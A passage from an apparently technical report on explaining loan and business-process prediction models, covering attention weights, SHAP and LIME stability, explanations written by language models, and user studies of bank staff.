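Here A_L holds the weights of layer L, averaged over the heads, I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and R₀ = I. Suppose a case has an offer and a call. In the first layer, the call puts a weight of 0.8 on the offer and 0.2 on itself, and in the second layer 0.1 on the offer and 0.9 on itself. If we look only at the second layer, the offer seems to hardly matter. Averaging with the residual connection changes the call's weights to 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The offer's share over both layers is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43.

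Rollout still ignores the values, and the equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes the method as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 explanation methods on image models. Rollout gave stable explanations but was poor at locating the relevant part of the image. It worked on only one of the seven transformer variants tested, because the others lack the weight matrix it needs. A bank that chose a more efficient kind of transformer might not be able to use it.

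### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, language researchers argued over whether attention explains a model's predictions. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared a model's predictions under different sets of attention weights. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the critique, very different weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction. In "Is attention interpretable?", Serrano and Smith also studied the effects of changing the weights, and warned against taking them at face value.

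Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with "Attention is not not Explanation", which objected to altering the attention weights of a trained model. As *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* recounts the objection, a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing those weights alone creates a model that training would not have produced. Their alternative was to fix the attention at uniform weights, train the rest of the network, and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the model did not need attention for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one plausible explanation among several, and propose testing whether a given pattern is plausible for the model.

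The two sides were partly answering different questions. If other weights would have led to the same prediction, the model's weights are not the only possible explanation, but they are the ones it used. That answers the objection that an explanation must be unique. It does not help when the value vectors are equal, because the weights then have no effect on the prediction, even though the model used them.

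### Comparisons with gradients and Shapley values

The weight-and-value example suggests correcting each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. In the example, the output is the sum of each weight times its value, so the gradient for a weight is its value. The products are 0.09 for the offer and 0.50 for the call, which are their true contributions. In a full transformer, the product only approximates the contribution, because later layers make the relationship between the weights and the output nonlinear.

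*Integrating attention* tested this on BERT, a text transformer, using film reviews and news articles that BERT classified. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). All the attention figures use only the weights that BERT's summary element gives to each word.

| Explanation | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
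| Random ranking | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Attention weights alone clearly beat a random ranking, so they contain information about what mattered. They were well behind SHAP on every measure except comprehensiveness for long reviews, where they came closer. Multiplying the weights by the gradient closed most of the gap and beat SHAP on that one measure. This also takes much less computation, because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SHAP has to run the model many times. The method sets negative gradients to zero, so it lists only the words that supported the predicted class.

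Attention and SHAP can also disagree. In *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), which models pedestrian numbers, attention ranked buildings within 100 metres as most important, but SHAP attributed little of the prediction to them. The researchers could not establish the cause.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to turn BERT's attention weights into importance scores. The network learned from words that people, or in two of the three datasets a language model, had marked as justifying the correct answer. On a grammar task left out of its training, it matched the human markings better than thirteen other methods, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly marked words) of 0.468 against 0.356 for the next best. This result measures plausibility (agreement with human explanations), not faithfulness (agreement with how the model reached its prediction).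 A lender that trained such a network on its staff's usual reasons for refusal would get those reasons back, even if the model had refused the loan for other reasons.

### Attention in recurrent networks for the loan log

The first attention models in business process research were recurrent networks. *Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (Wickramanayake, He and colleagues, 2021) presents two that predict the next activity in the 2012 loan log. Both calculate an event attention α for each event, and an attribute attention β for its activity, the employee and the time since the case began. Each network multiplies the inputs by α and β, adds up the results over all events and predicts from the total. The "shared" network calculates β from all the attributes together, while the "specialised" network calculates it for each attribute separately.

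The shared network was slightly more accurate on completed events, at 78.6% against 77.7%. On completed work items, the two networks reached 84.4% and 83.8%, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier model. The researchers attribute the gain over earlier models to elapsed time, which those models did not use.

They then examined the weights at two points in the process. After the bank had provisionally accepted an application, both networks often predicted, with a probability of only about 0.55, that an employee would next fill in missing information. Their attention was mostly on the fact that "role 112", probably an automated system, had performed the last step. The researchers concluded that the cases were almost identical up to this point, so the networks were predicting the most common next step for that role.

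The second point was the call after an offer. When predicting that the customer would return the signed offer, the shared network gave most weight to the last three calls, and the specialised network gave most weight to the latest sending of an offer. When predicting cancellation or refusal, both networks gave high weight to elapsed time and repeated calls, much as one would expect in Jansen's case.

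Wickramanayake and colleagues did not test faithfulness, because they considered explanations taken from inside the model to be faithful to it. They compared the explanations with knowledge of the process and found the specialised network's focus on the offer more sensible. This is again a judgment of plausibility, because each explanation describes its own network and both could be accurate.

The specialised design avoids part of the weight-and-value problem. It represents each activity and employee as a 0 or 1, so for an activity that occurred, α × β is exactly what enters the total. Elapsed time is not a 0 or 1, so its contribution also depends on its value. The final layer can also use one part of the total much more than another.

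### One case, three explanations

In *Generating multi-level explanations for process outcome predictions*, Wickramanayake, Ouyang and colleagues argued that explanations of single events are of little use to business users. A process analyst would rather read that a case had seven follow-up calls than that a call at step 15 had a high weight. They therefore trained three models on each of three logs, both Dutch loan logs and one of farm subsidies: a logistic regression for a global explanation, a recurrent network with attention for the influence of single events, and a new network, XD²-net, for local explanations based on whole-case features such as the number of calls. For the 2012 loan log they merged cancelled and declined applications into one "unsuccessful" outcome, so models trained on it cannot distinguish a customer who lost interest from one the bank turned down.

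In one case from that log, the bank had followed up its offer seven times in 11 days, and the models predicted failure. XD²-net attributed the prediction mainly to the follow-ups. The attention weights were highest for the elapsed time at the fifteenth event, followed by the last follow-up. The logistic regression gave follow-ups only marginal importance in general. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations can conflict because they come from three separately trained models, and each is faithful at most to its own model.

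The attention weights were least helpful for successful applications, where they often pointed only to the first event. For one loan of about €6,000, the largest weight, 0.64, was on the elapsed time at event 1. Elapsed time is counted from the start of the case, so at event 1 it is zero for every application. The network therefore multiplies this weight by zero, and the input cannot distinguish this applicant from any other. A case handler who saw "elapsed time: 0.64" could not tell from it that the input was uninformative.

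### The Bayreuth study of transformers

*Attention Please* (Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024), a University of Bayreuth study, tested attention in transformers that predict the next activity, using eight event logs, four of them versions of the 2012 loan log. The transformer has four heads and receives only activity names, not times, amounts or employees. Its average F1 score over the eight logs was 0.74.

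Following Wiegreffe and Pinter, the researchers first trained ordinary transformers and versions whose attention parameters stayed fixed at uniform values, five times each. For every test case, they compared the attention weights and predictions of the two. They measured the difference in predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one model gives two activities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance is 0.2. Very different weights with nearly identical predictions would be evidence against attention as an explanation. On the full loan log, both the weights and the predictions differed considerably, and the researchers concluded that attention could be trusted.

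In a second experiment, the researchers removed one event at a time, either by replacing it in the input with a blank symbol or by leaving it there and setting its rows and columns in the attention matrices to zero. The two methods gave almost the same predictions on nearly all the logs. The researchers concluded that particular weights are relevant to the prediction and can explain it.

These experiments support the premise that attention is part of the calculation, but they hardly test whether a larger weight means a larger contribution. Fixing the attention parameters can change predictions because it makes the model worse. In the second experiment, the call with weight 0.1 and value 5 would pass as easily as the offer with weight 0.9 and value 0.1, because both methods of removing an event also remove its value. The two methods would also agree if neither changed the prediction.

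Käppel and colleagues then used the weights to draw a graph of what the model learned about the process. Their simpler method, the Backward Explainer, makes random changes to a prefix and keeps the versions that leave the prediction almost unchanged. It adds up the attention each activity receives across all heads in these versions and keeps the activities whose total is above a threshold. It draws arrows from these activities to the likely next ones, and merges the graphs for all prefixes into one. For example, if "offer sent" and "call" passed the threshold and the model predicted that the signed offer would be returned next, the graph would have an arrow from each of them to "offer returned".

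The Attention Exploration Explainer also hides combinations of the important activities and runs the model again. If hiding an activity leaves the prediction unchanged, the activity gets a negative score, however much attention it received. This method is stronger than reading the weights alone, but part of its evidence comes from altering the input, as with SHAP. Its results on the four loan logs are below.

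| Version of the 2012 log | Correctness | Completeness | Continuity | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Offer events | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Work items | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Completed work items | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Correctness is the correlation between the importance the explainer assigns to an activity and the activity's importance to the model, measured by hiding the activity. Completeness measures how well the graph reproduces the model's predictions. Continuity measures how similar the explanations are for similar cases, and contrastivity measures how much they differ for different cases.

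The correctness scores are the study's best evidence that attention helps find activities that matter. The completeness score of 0.07 means that the graph for the full log misses most of what the model predicts, although the arrows it contains are often right. The researchers attribute the low contrastivity to the model, which falls back on the most common paths because its only input is activity names. They did not compare their methods with SHAP, LIME or gradients because they considered those mostly local. They also added up the weights of all four heads without examining what each head does. The study tested predictions of the next activity, so a bank cannot assume that the results apply to predicting cancellation.

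### Attention to the fields of an event

Spaeh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer*, report a more direct test on loan data. Their model, developed at the process-mining company Celonis, uses one attention step to combine the fields of each event, such as the amount requested, the employee and the credit score. An ordinary transformer then processes the sequence of events.

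Researchers took 48 confident predictions per log, replaced one field at a time with its value from another case, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. In the 2012 log, replacing the field with the highest attention weight caused the largest fall for 94% of predictions, against 20% by chance. For offers in the 2017 log, the figure was 83%, against 8.3% by chance. Replacing the top field lowered the probability by an average of 0.79 in the 2012 log and 0.34 for the 2017 offers, while replacing a field with a middling weight had no measurable effect.

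In one case from 2017, the model gave 95% of its attention to the credit score and predicted with near certainty that the customer would accept the offer. Replacing that score with one from another case reduced the probability of acceptance to zero. When a single field determines the prediction like this, a validator should check whether the bank recorded it before the customer replied.

Attention probably works better here because this step comes before any layer has mixed the fields together. Even so, someone reading only the weights would conclude that the activity name hardly mattered, although it contained more information about the next activity than any other field. It received less attention than an even split would have given it. The transformer already receives the activity by another route, so the attention step can give it little weight.

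An explanation of Jansen's calls would need this test run on attention between events, but Spaeh and colleagues only inspected those weights. In three logs with long cases, they found that about half of the attention went to events at least four steps back.

### Networks that explain themselves

Ordinary training adjusts attention weights to improve predictions and does not reward them for being good explanations. A self-explaining network has the explanation built into its design. XD²-net calculates the probability of an outcome as

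P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁θ₁h₁ + … + w_kθ_kh_k))

Each h is a feature of the whole case, such as the number of calls, and each w is a weight that stays the same for all cases. The θs differ from case to case because they come from a recurrent network that reads the full sequence of events. Suppose b is −0.5, the number of calls is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 with wθ = 2, and the loan amount is 0.5 with wθ = −0.6. Starting from b, the calls add 1.6 to the log-odds and the loan amount subtracts 0.3, which gives 0.8, or a probability of 69%.

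These contributions are exact and have a direction, but the researchers report wθ as a feature's importance and leave out h, which brings back the weight-and-value problem. A bank should report the full product. The formula also does not explain why the recurrent network produced its θs. If another call also changed the θ for the loan amount, the call's effect on the prediction would differ from the contribution listed for calls.

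The networks in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* are trained to give short and sufficient explanations, so a validator can test directly whether the inputs in an explanation are enough to produce the prediction. XD²-net, too, can explain only its own predictions. Logistic regression is a simpler alternative, and in tests by Wickramanayake and colleagues the deep networks outperformed it only when they had many cases to learn from.

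### What a bank can use attention for

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, since the model calculates them anyway. A validator can use them to search thousands of cases for suspicious patterns, such as a model that gives nearly all its attention to one field or to the employee who handled the last step. The validator then has to change that input and run the model again, because an input with a high weight may have had no effect on the prediction. It is riskier to infer from a low weight that the model ignored an input. A credit model may give a low weight to a stand-in for age and still use it, since the information may reach the prediction through another position or a residual connection.

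Attention weights alone cannot support a reason for refusal given in a US notice, because they do not show which factors lowered the applicant's score. If a credit model gives 0.6 of its attention to mortgage payments, that weight is consistent with regular payments raising the score or missed ones lowering it. The weights in each row also add up to 1, so an input can have the largest weight even if none made much difference to the score.

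Attention weight times gradient is a better starting point than the weight alone. A lender would have to keep the negative products, which the BERT study discarded, to see which inputs counted for the applicant and which against. It would also have to test the results on its own credit model, because results on film reviews and news articles are poor evidence of how the method performs on loan applications. If the lender confirms a reason by changing the input and watching the score, that test, not the attention calculation, supports the notice.

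Attention weights face another obstacle in the European Union because, like a formula, they describe computing steps, and the Court of Justice did not accept such a description as an intelligible explanation. For a file of 11 events like Jansen's, a transformer with four layers of four heads produces 1,936 attention weights. An applicant could not learn from any of them what change in their data would have led to a different result.

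## Consistency: whether explanations agree with one another

A bank rarely knows the correct explanation of a prediction, so it usually can't check SHAP values or attention weights against one. It can more easily check whether explanations agree with one another, which it can do in four ways.

| Comparison | What changes | What disagreement can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Between methods, on one model | The method | The methods measure different things, or one is inaccurate |
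| Between runs of one method | Only the random sampling | The explanation contains noise |
| Between retrained or equally accurate models | The model | The models use different inputs |
| Between similar cases | The case | The model treats the cases differently, or the explanation contains noise |

Disagreement between runs is always a fault, because the model, the case and the method are the same each time. The other kinds of disagreement can be legitimate.

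### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the overlap of the top k, the share of the k most important inputs in one list that also appear in the other. A stricter version, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared inputs by the number of different inputs in the two lists together. Kendall's tau compares the order. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both lists put the same one first:

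τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 no relation and −1 reversed order. Suppose two methods rank five factors behind the same refusal.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit history | Card use |
| 2 | Card use | Credit history |
| 3 | Income | Late payments |
| 4 | Inquiries | Income |
| 5 | Late payments | Inquiries |

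The two top-three lists share two factors, so their overlap is 2/3, or 0.67, and their Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Of the ten pairs of factors, seven are in the same order in both rankings and three are not, which gives a Kendall's tau of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

For a US notice, overlap matters more than tau because the lender does not have to rank the reasons it lists. Tau is more useful to a validator who tracks the importance of inputs over time. Neither measure captures direction, so two methods could both rank income first but disagree on whether it raised or lowered the risk.

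Explanations can agree without being faithful to the model. A method that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be consistent, even if the model relied on other factors. Two different methods can also share a mistake. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually vary inputs as if they were independent, so both may reflect the model's behaviour on combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have.

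### SHAP against LIME on loan applications

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications, about 22% of which ended in default. The model combined four sets of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, and reached an AUC of 0.954 on 6,517 held-back applications. The researchers ran SHAP on 100 of these and LIME on 50, then averaged the results into one global ranking per method.

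SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs. The model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty. Their top three lists had only one input in common. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. SHAP ranked the loan as a share of income first, and LIME ranked it third.

For the eight shared inputs, tau was 0.43, meaning the two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. A random ordering would give a tau at least this far from zero about 18% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. With only eight inputs, the test could easily miss moderate agreement. The two rankings also cover different numbers of applicants, which may account for some of the disagreement.

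Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME measures only the effect of small changes to the applicant's data, so it can give almost no weight to a long record of late payments that SHAP counts heavily. A lender therefore has to decide what its notice should explain before it chooses a method.

Averaging the methods does not avoid that decision. Pratama and Tseng rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores and averaged them, but concluded from their results that this does not produce a consensus. They consider it more defensible to combine the two sets of top inputs and ignore their rankings.

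### Repeated runs of one method

LIME creates random variants of a case each time it runs, so its explanation can change between runs even when the case and the model stay the same. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of this instability. The first is the average share of selected inputs that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. The second checks whether an input's weights in two runs have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The second measure can rate a bad explanation as stable, because a very noisy fit has wide intervals, which overlap easily.

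They tested LIME on a gradient-boosted credit model trained on 56,311 applications from several Italian lenders. For one applicant whom the model correctly rated a good payer, they ran LIME ten times with each of two settings. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the main factors were the credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With a poorly chosen neighbourhood width and penalty on large weights, the runs gave totally different explanations. Calculating both measures took about 10 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could do it for every refusal. They warn that agreement between runs does not guarantee that the explanation matches the model closely.

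SHAP's explanations can also vary when it estimates contributions from a random sample of reference cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a refused applicant whose top three factors in one run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same model and applicant listed savings, checking account status and credit history. The lists did not overlap, even though the model was confident in its prediction.

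That model was a transformer, but it reads the columns of an application form, not a sequence of events. The researchers explained each test case five times, using 100 reference cases per run. On German Credit, a small credit dataset, the input with the highest average importance ranked first in about 96% of runs. On a larger dataset, with 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs, that share was only 70%, and the top input differed between two runs 43% of the time. The method could evaluate all 1,024 combinations of the ten inputs, so the variation probably came from the choice of reference cases.

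How serious this looks depends heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the numerical distance between the contributions in each pair of runs, and compared both distance and overlap of the top three with benchmarks from randomised explanations. Almost no pair exceeded the benchmark by distance, but 49% did by overlap for the transformer on the larger dataset. Tiny numerical changes reorder contributions that are nearly equal, and a notice lists only the names at the top.

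Replacing the random reference cases with a small set of typical ones, chosen by grouping similar borrowers, made the runs agree much better but often moved them away from the explanation that used all the training cases. For a decision tree on the larger dataset, the top three differed from that fuller explanation by more than the benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random reference cases, so a bank that judged its explanations only by how well they repeat would have chosen the worse method.

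Using more reference cases or more runs reduces the noise. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once each, or roughly 10 seconds per borrower. At that rate, ten runs for a refused applicant would take less than two minutes, which seems reasonable for a loan decision. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the results vary across runs instead of presenting a single run as the explanation.

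### Consistency on event logs

Velmurugan and colleagues found that SHAP gave the same explanation every time on the event logs they studied (a stability of 1.00), probably because their model used decision trees, for which SHAP has an exact method. LIME was less stable. On the 2012 loan log, the stability of its weights was 0.85 with one model for cases of all lengths and 0.67 with a separate model for each length. LIME was least stable when every event had its own columns in the data.

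Another comparison covered 27 event logs derived from hospital records, Italian traffic fines and the 2017 loan log, with separate versions for accepted, refused and cancelled loans. The researchers explained logistic regression and gradient-boosted tree models. For all the logs, they summarised each case's events as totals and averages and trained a single model. For some logs, they also gave each event its own columns and trained a separate model for each case length. They ran every global method twice.

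| Global method | Events summarised | Separate columns for each event |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling an input and measuring the added error | Both runs agreed | Both runs agreed, except on longer prefixes of refused loans |
| Shifting an input slightly and measuring the change in prediction | No similarity between runs | Similar leading inputs for refused loans and traffic fines, none for hospital cases |
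| SHAP | Agreed for logistic regression; for trees, the order changed below first place on most logs | Same pattern |

SHAP's results thus depended on the model, not on how the data were prepared. The researchers repeated the entire procedure, so the changes for the trees may have come from retraining rather than from SHAP itself.

With separate columns, the number of inputs grows with every event and many of them are related, which explains much of LIME's inconsistency. Among thousands of columns, nearly all the random variants are about equally far from the case, so LIME cannot concentrate on the near ones. The selected inputs generally changed a lot between runs, although for one cancelled loan LIME's runs shared 94% of them on average. The logistic regression's weights showed no agreement on almost every log where one outcome was much rarer than the other.

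For individual cases, LIME and SHAP rarely identified the same inputs or gave them the same strength and direction, however the researchers prepared the data. The cancelled loan was a partial exception, as both methods ranked an input based on the credit score first or second. The researchers ran these tests on logistic regressions and trees, so a bank using a transformer would need to repeat them.

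### Retrained and equally accurate models

Banks retrain their models as new data comes in. Even with the same data, training usually involves random choices, so it produces a slightly different model each time. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally good, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each, the researchers ranked 79 inputs by their total SHAP contribution. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which extends the comparison to many rankings at once:

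W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of inputs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's rank total and the average rank total. W ranges from 0 to 1, and was 0.98.

The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The middle ranks varied much more. An indicator that the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The high W partly reflects agreement about inputs that hardly matter. The input that ranked last in every model marked accounts that were eight months behind in April, which applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts.

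*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) shows the same effect more clearly in models that use 47 inputs to predict how a shipment travels. Across different kinds of model, the full rankings of the inputs had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, but the average Jaccard similarity of the top five was only 0.44, or about three shared inputs out of five. Retraining changed the top five less for gradient-boosted trees, where two retrained versions had an average similarity of 0.80, than for a simple neural network, where the average was 0.38.

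Lin and Wang conclude that a lender should be wary of citing an input with an unstable rank in an adverse action notice. This only partly follows, because their rankings describe whole portfolios and a notice concerns one applicant. The notice also has to describe the model that made the decision, even if the next version would have relied on other inputs.

Models that work differently can have different explanations. Pratama and Tseng found that their logistic regression gave large weights to the interest rate and to a previous default on file, while their combined model ranked these 12th and 16th out of 17. The combined model relied instead on the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflects both. Each ranking could be accurate for its own model. The rankings from their five component models were more alike, with an average top-ten overlap of 0.86 and a tau of 0.78. All five put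 the loan grade and the loan's share of income in their top three.

Related inputs make such differences hard to avoid. If a missed payment appears in both the bank's ledger and the bureau's file, one trained model may use the ledger entry and the next the bureau entry. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between them, so it can't be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly related inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its experiments, with 50 models trained on the same data, 23% of input pairs had an unstable order, and the least stable pair came out in a different order about half the time.

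The lender can give up completeness by treating the two entries as one factor. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) reports an example with related inputs in which grouping sharply reduced the differences between similar models' explanations. The Wells Fargo procedure groups inputs for other reasons but has the same advantage.

Dataset size seems to affect whether a lender should worry more about inconsistency from its model or from its explanation method. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed SHAP explanations more on their smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the larger ones.

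### Explanations written by language models

Some researchers have tried having a language model write the explanation, since a list of contributions is not a letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loans from the US lender LendingClub. They had trained a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on 24 inputs and ranked those inputs for each of 500 applicants.

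When the language models had to return the ranking unchanged, one of 3,000 outputs contained an error, which turned "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" into a count for the past two months. The test covered only copying, with no prose or statements about direction.

The researchers then withheld the ranking. They gave the language models the applicant's data and the predicted risk, and asked them to name the four inputs that mattered most. The table gives the average overlap with the true top four, first with no examples and then with two solved examples.

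| Language model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give 0.17 on average, so two of the language models did worse than chance on the logistic regression. The researchers suggest that these models relied on general ideas about credit risk. Stronger language models now exist, but they would have the same problem, because it isn't possible to tell from an applicant's data which of several related inputs the credit model used. A refusal letter written this way would list believable reasons that the lender had not checked.

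Pratama and Tseng's test was closer to a real letter. They gave Phi-2, a small language model, the four factors that contributed most to the credit model's prediction, with the direction of each, and asked it for a two- or three-sentence explanation. They checked one explanation in detail, for a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%. In the explanation, the applicant's age, income and venture purpose raised the risk, but in the attributions all three lowered it. The explanation also left out the loan amount, which had contributed about three times as much as any other input, and cited age, which was not among the four factors supplied.

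One text from a small, old model isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and current models would probably make this mistake less often. But Phi-2 ran on a setting that produces the same text every time, so repeating the test would not have exposed the error. The researchers propose that before a lender uses such a text, software should check that it names only factors from the supplied list, matches their directions, and mentions the largest contribution. Any one of these checks would have stopped this text. They compare the text only with the attributions, so they can't catch errors in the attributions themselves.

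### Two similar applicants, two sets of reasons

Suppose a lender refuses two applicants on the same day whose records are identical except that one uses 49% of a card limit and the other 51%. The credit model adds a penalty above 50%, so the first applicant's notice lists credit history first and the second's lists card use first. Both notices can be accurate, because the model treated the applicants differently. The applicants may reasonably object to such a sharp threshold, but that is a complaint about the model, not the explanations.

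Now suppose that both applicants use 49%, and that inquiries contribute 0.42 and credit history 0.40 to each refusal. If the notice has room for only one of these factors and the method's random error is about 0.05, that error alone may put "inquiries" on one applicant's notice and "credit history" on the other's. The first might stop applying for cards while the second looks for a mistake in the recorded length of an account.

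To tell the two situations apart, a bank has to look at what the model did as well as at the explanations. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation, as well as with the change in the applicant's data. The internal representation matters because a model can reach the same score for two people through different computations.

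Many published tests change only the data. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports how stable explanations are under small, realistic changes to a record. On German Credit, LIME's scores (higher is more stable) ranged from 0.64 for one type of gradient-boosted tree model to 0.79 for a random forest. The model therefore affected the result even though the explanation method was the same. Pratama and Tseng sorted the 100 applicants whose results they explained into five groups and found that contributions within a group varied by more than their average size. This is weak evidence about near-identical applicants, because groups of about 20 can be quite mixed and averages near zero inflate the measure.

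Random differences between explanations also make discrimination harder to detect. If an older and a younger applicant with the same finances receive different reasons, the model may have used a stand-in for age. But when reasons also vary by chance, such a difference is weak evidence, and a lender could dismiss a real pattern as noise.

The lender can address this by running the explanation many times and averaging the results, or by using the Wells Fargo procedure, which gives the same answer each time because its reference is fixed. With that procedure, the reasons still depend on which reference the lender picks.

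Two nearly equal factors are best treated as a tie, so the lender in the example could list both inquiries and credit history. It should also keep the model version, the reference cases and the original results on file. Otherwise, an applicant in the European Union who contests a refusal may get one explanation in the first letter and a different one from the reviewer, and the bank could not show which one described the decision.

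## Usefulness: whether explanations help the staff who handle loans

An explanation can be faithful to the model and identical each time the bank runs it without helping the person who has to act on it. When Jansen's file shows a 0.80 chance of cancellation and lists the phases that contributed to it, the handler still has to decide whether to phone again. Researchers who study whether explanations help with such decisions measure several things, and a good result on one measure is weak evidence of good results on the others.

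### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it would mean for Jansen's handler | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows that the offer and the calls raised the prediction | Questions about what the explanation shows |
| Trust | Feels confident in the prediction and willing to use it | Ratings on a scale |
| Better decisions | Keeps more customers, or wastes fewer calls, than without the explanation | Results compared with those of people who had no explanation |
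| Knowing when to overrule | Follows the model where it is right and departs from it where it is wrong | Acceptance of right and wrong predictions, counted separately |

The human oversight required by the AI Act and the human review required by the consumer credit directive depend mainly on staff understanding the model and knowing when to overrule it, because they need to recognise its mistakes. Neither law requires staff to trust the model, and complete trust would keep them from questioning its decisions.

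Overruling is also the hardest of the four to do well. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases, and staff overrule a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions, the staff and the model together are right in

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

of all cases. This exceeds a only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). If the model is right 85% of the time, staff must be almost six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one before they add anything. If it is right 96% of the time, they must be 24 times as likely. An explanation that makes staff more sceptical across the board will therefore do harm when the model is good.

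Acting on a workflow model's prediction can make it wrong. If the handler phones Jansen because of the 0.80 prediction of cancellation and Jansen then signs, the prediction was useful even though it turned out wrong. A bank therefore has to judge its handlers by how many customers they keep, not by how often they agree with the model.

### Reading the explanations

Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues (2022), in *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics*, built Shapley values into IBM's commercial process-mining software and tested whether people could understand them. The tool predicted the total cost of closing a customer's bank account and listed the "influencers" that raised or lowered the prediction for each case. Most of the 20 users worked for an IT services company, some were students, and all knew something about process mining. They watched an eight-minute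 video and then completed 18 tasks.

The average accuracy was 0.86. Nearly everyone could name the strongest influencer for a given case (0.95) and say whether it raised or lowered the predicted cost (0.90). Users did worst (0.58) at explaining an influencer based on the case's cost to date. One user did not understand how a cost could influence the cost. The developers had added that input, which was not in the bank's own records, to improve the predictions. Workflow models for loans use many inputs of this kind, such as elapsed time and the number of calls so far, so handlers could easily have the same trouble.

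These tasks tested only understanding, since users reported what was on the screen and never had to decide what to do about a case. Their overall satisfaction score was 2.83 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost the same as the published average of 2.82 for software in general.

*Explainable predictive process monitoring: a user evaluation*, by Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2024), asked people to make decisions. They interviewed eight experts in business processes, four of whom also specialised in predicting how cases unfold. Each interview lasted between 68 and 109 minutes. One scenario was about treating fractures, and the other was about a bank closing customers' accounts. The experts worked with three charts, which showed the SHAP values for one case, how those values changed as the case went on, and the average outcome for each activity across the whole log.

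The experts generally found the charts easy to use, after some initial mistakes. Two thought the inputs were listed in order of importance and one thought they were in order of time, but the order meant nothing. Several reached the right decision for the wrong reason, which counting only right answers would have missed. In the task on how the values changed over time, four looked only at the last point on the chart because they thought later predictions were more accurate, and they were right by coincidence.

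The four specialists understood the charts better but were less willing to act on them. They repeatedly pointed out that the charts showed correlations, not causes, and one would not recommend anything for that reason. The other experts made firm recommendations, often from their own knowledge of the field. The specialists' caution is justified in a case like Jansen's, where the calls raise the predicted chance of cancellation but may still be helping. Most of the experts wanted a list of the available actions and a way to see what would happen under each. Some also asked for similar past cases with known outcomes.

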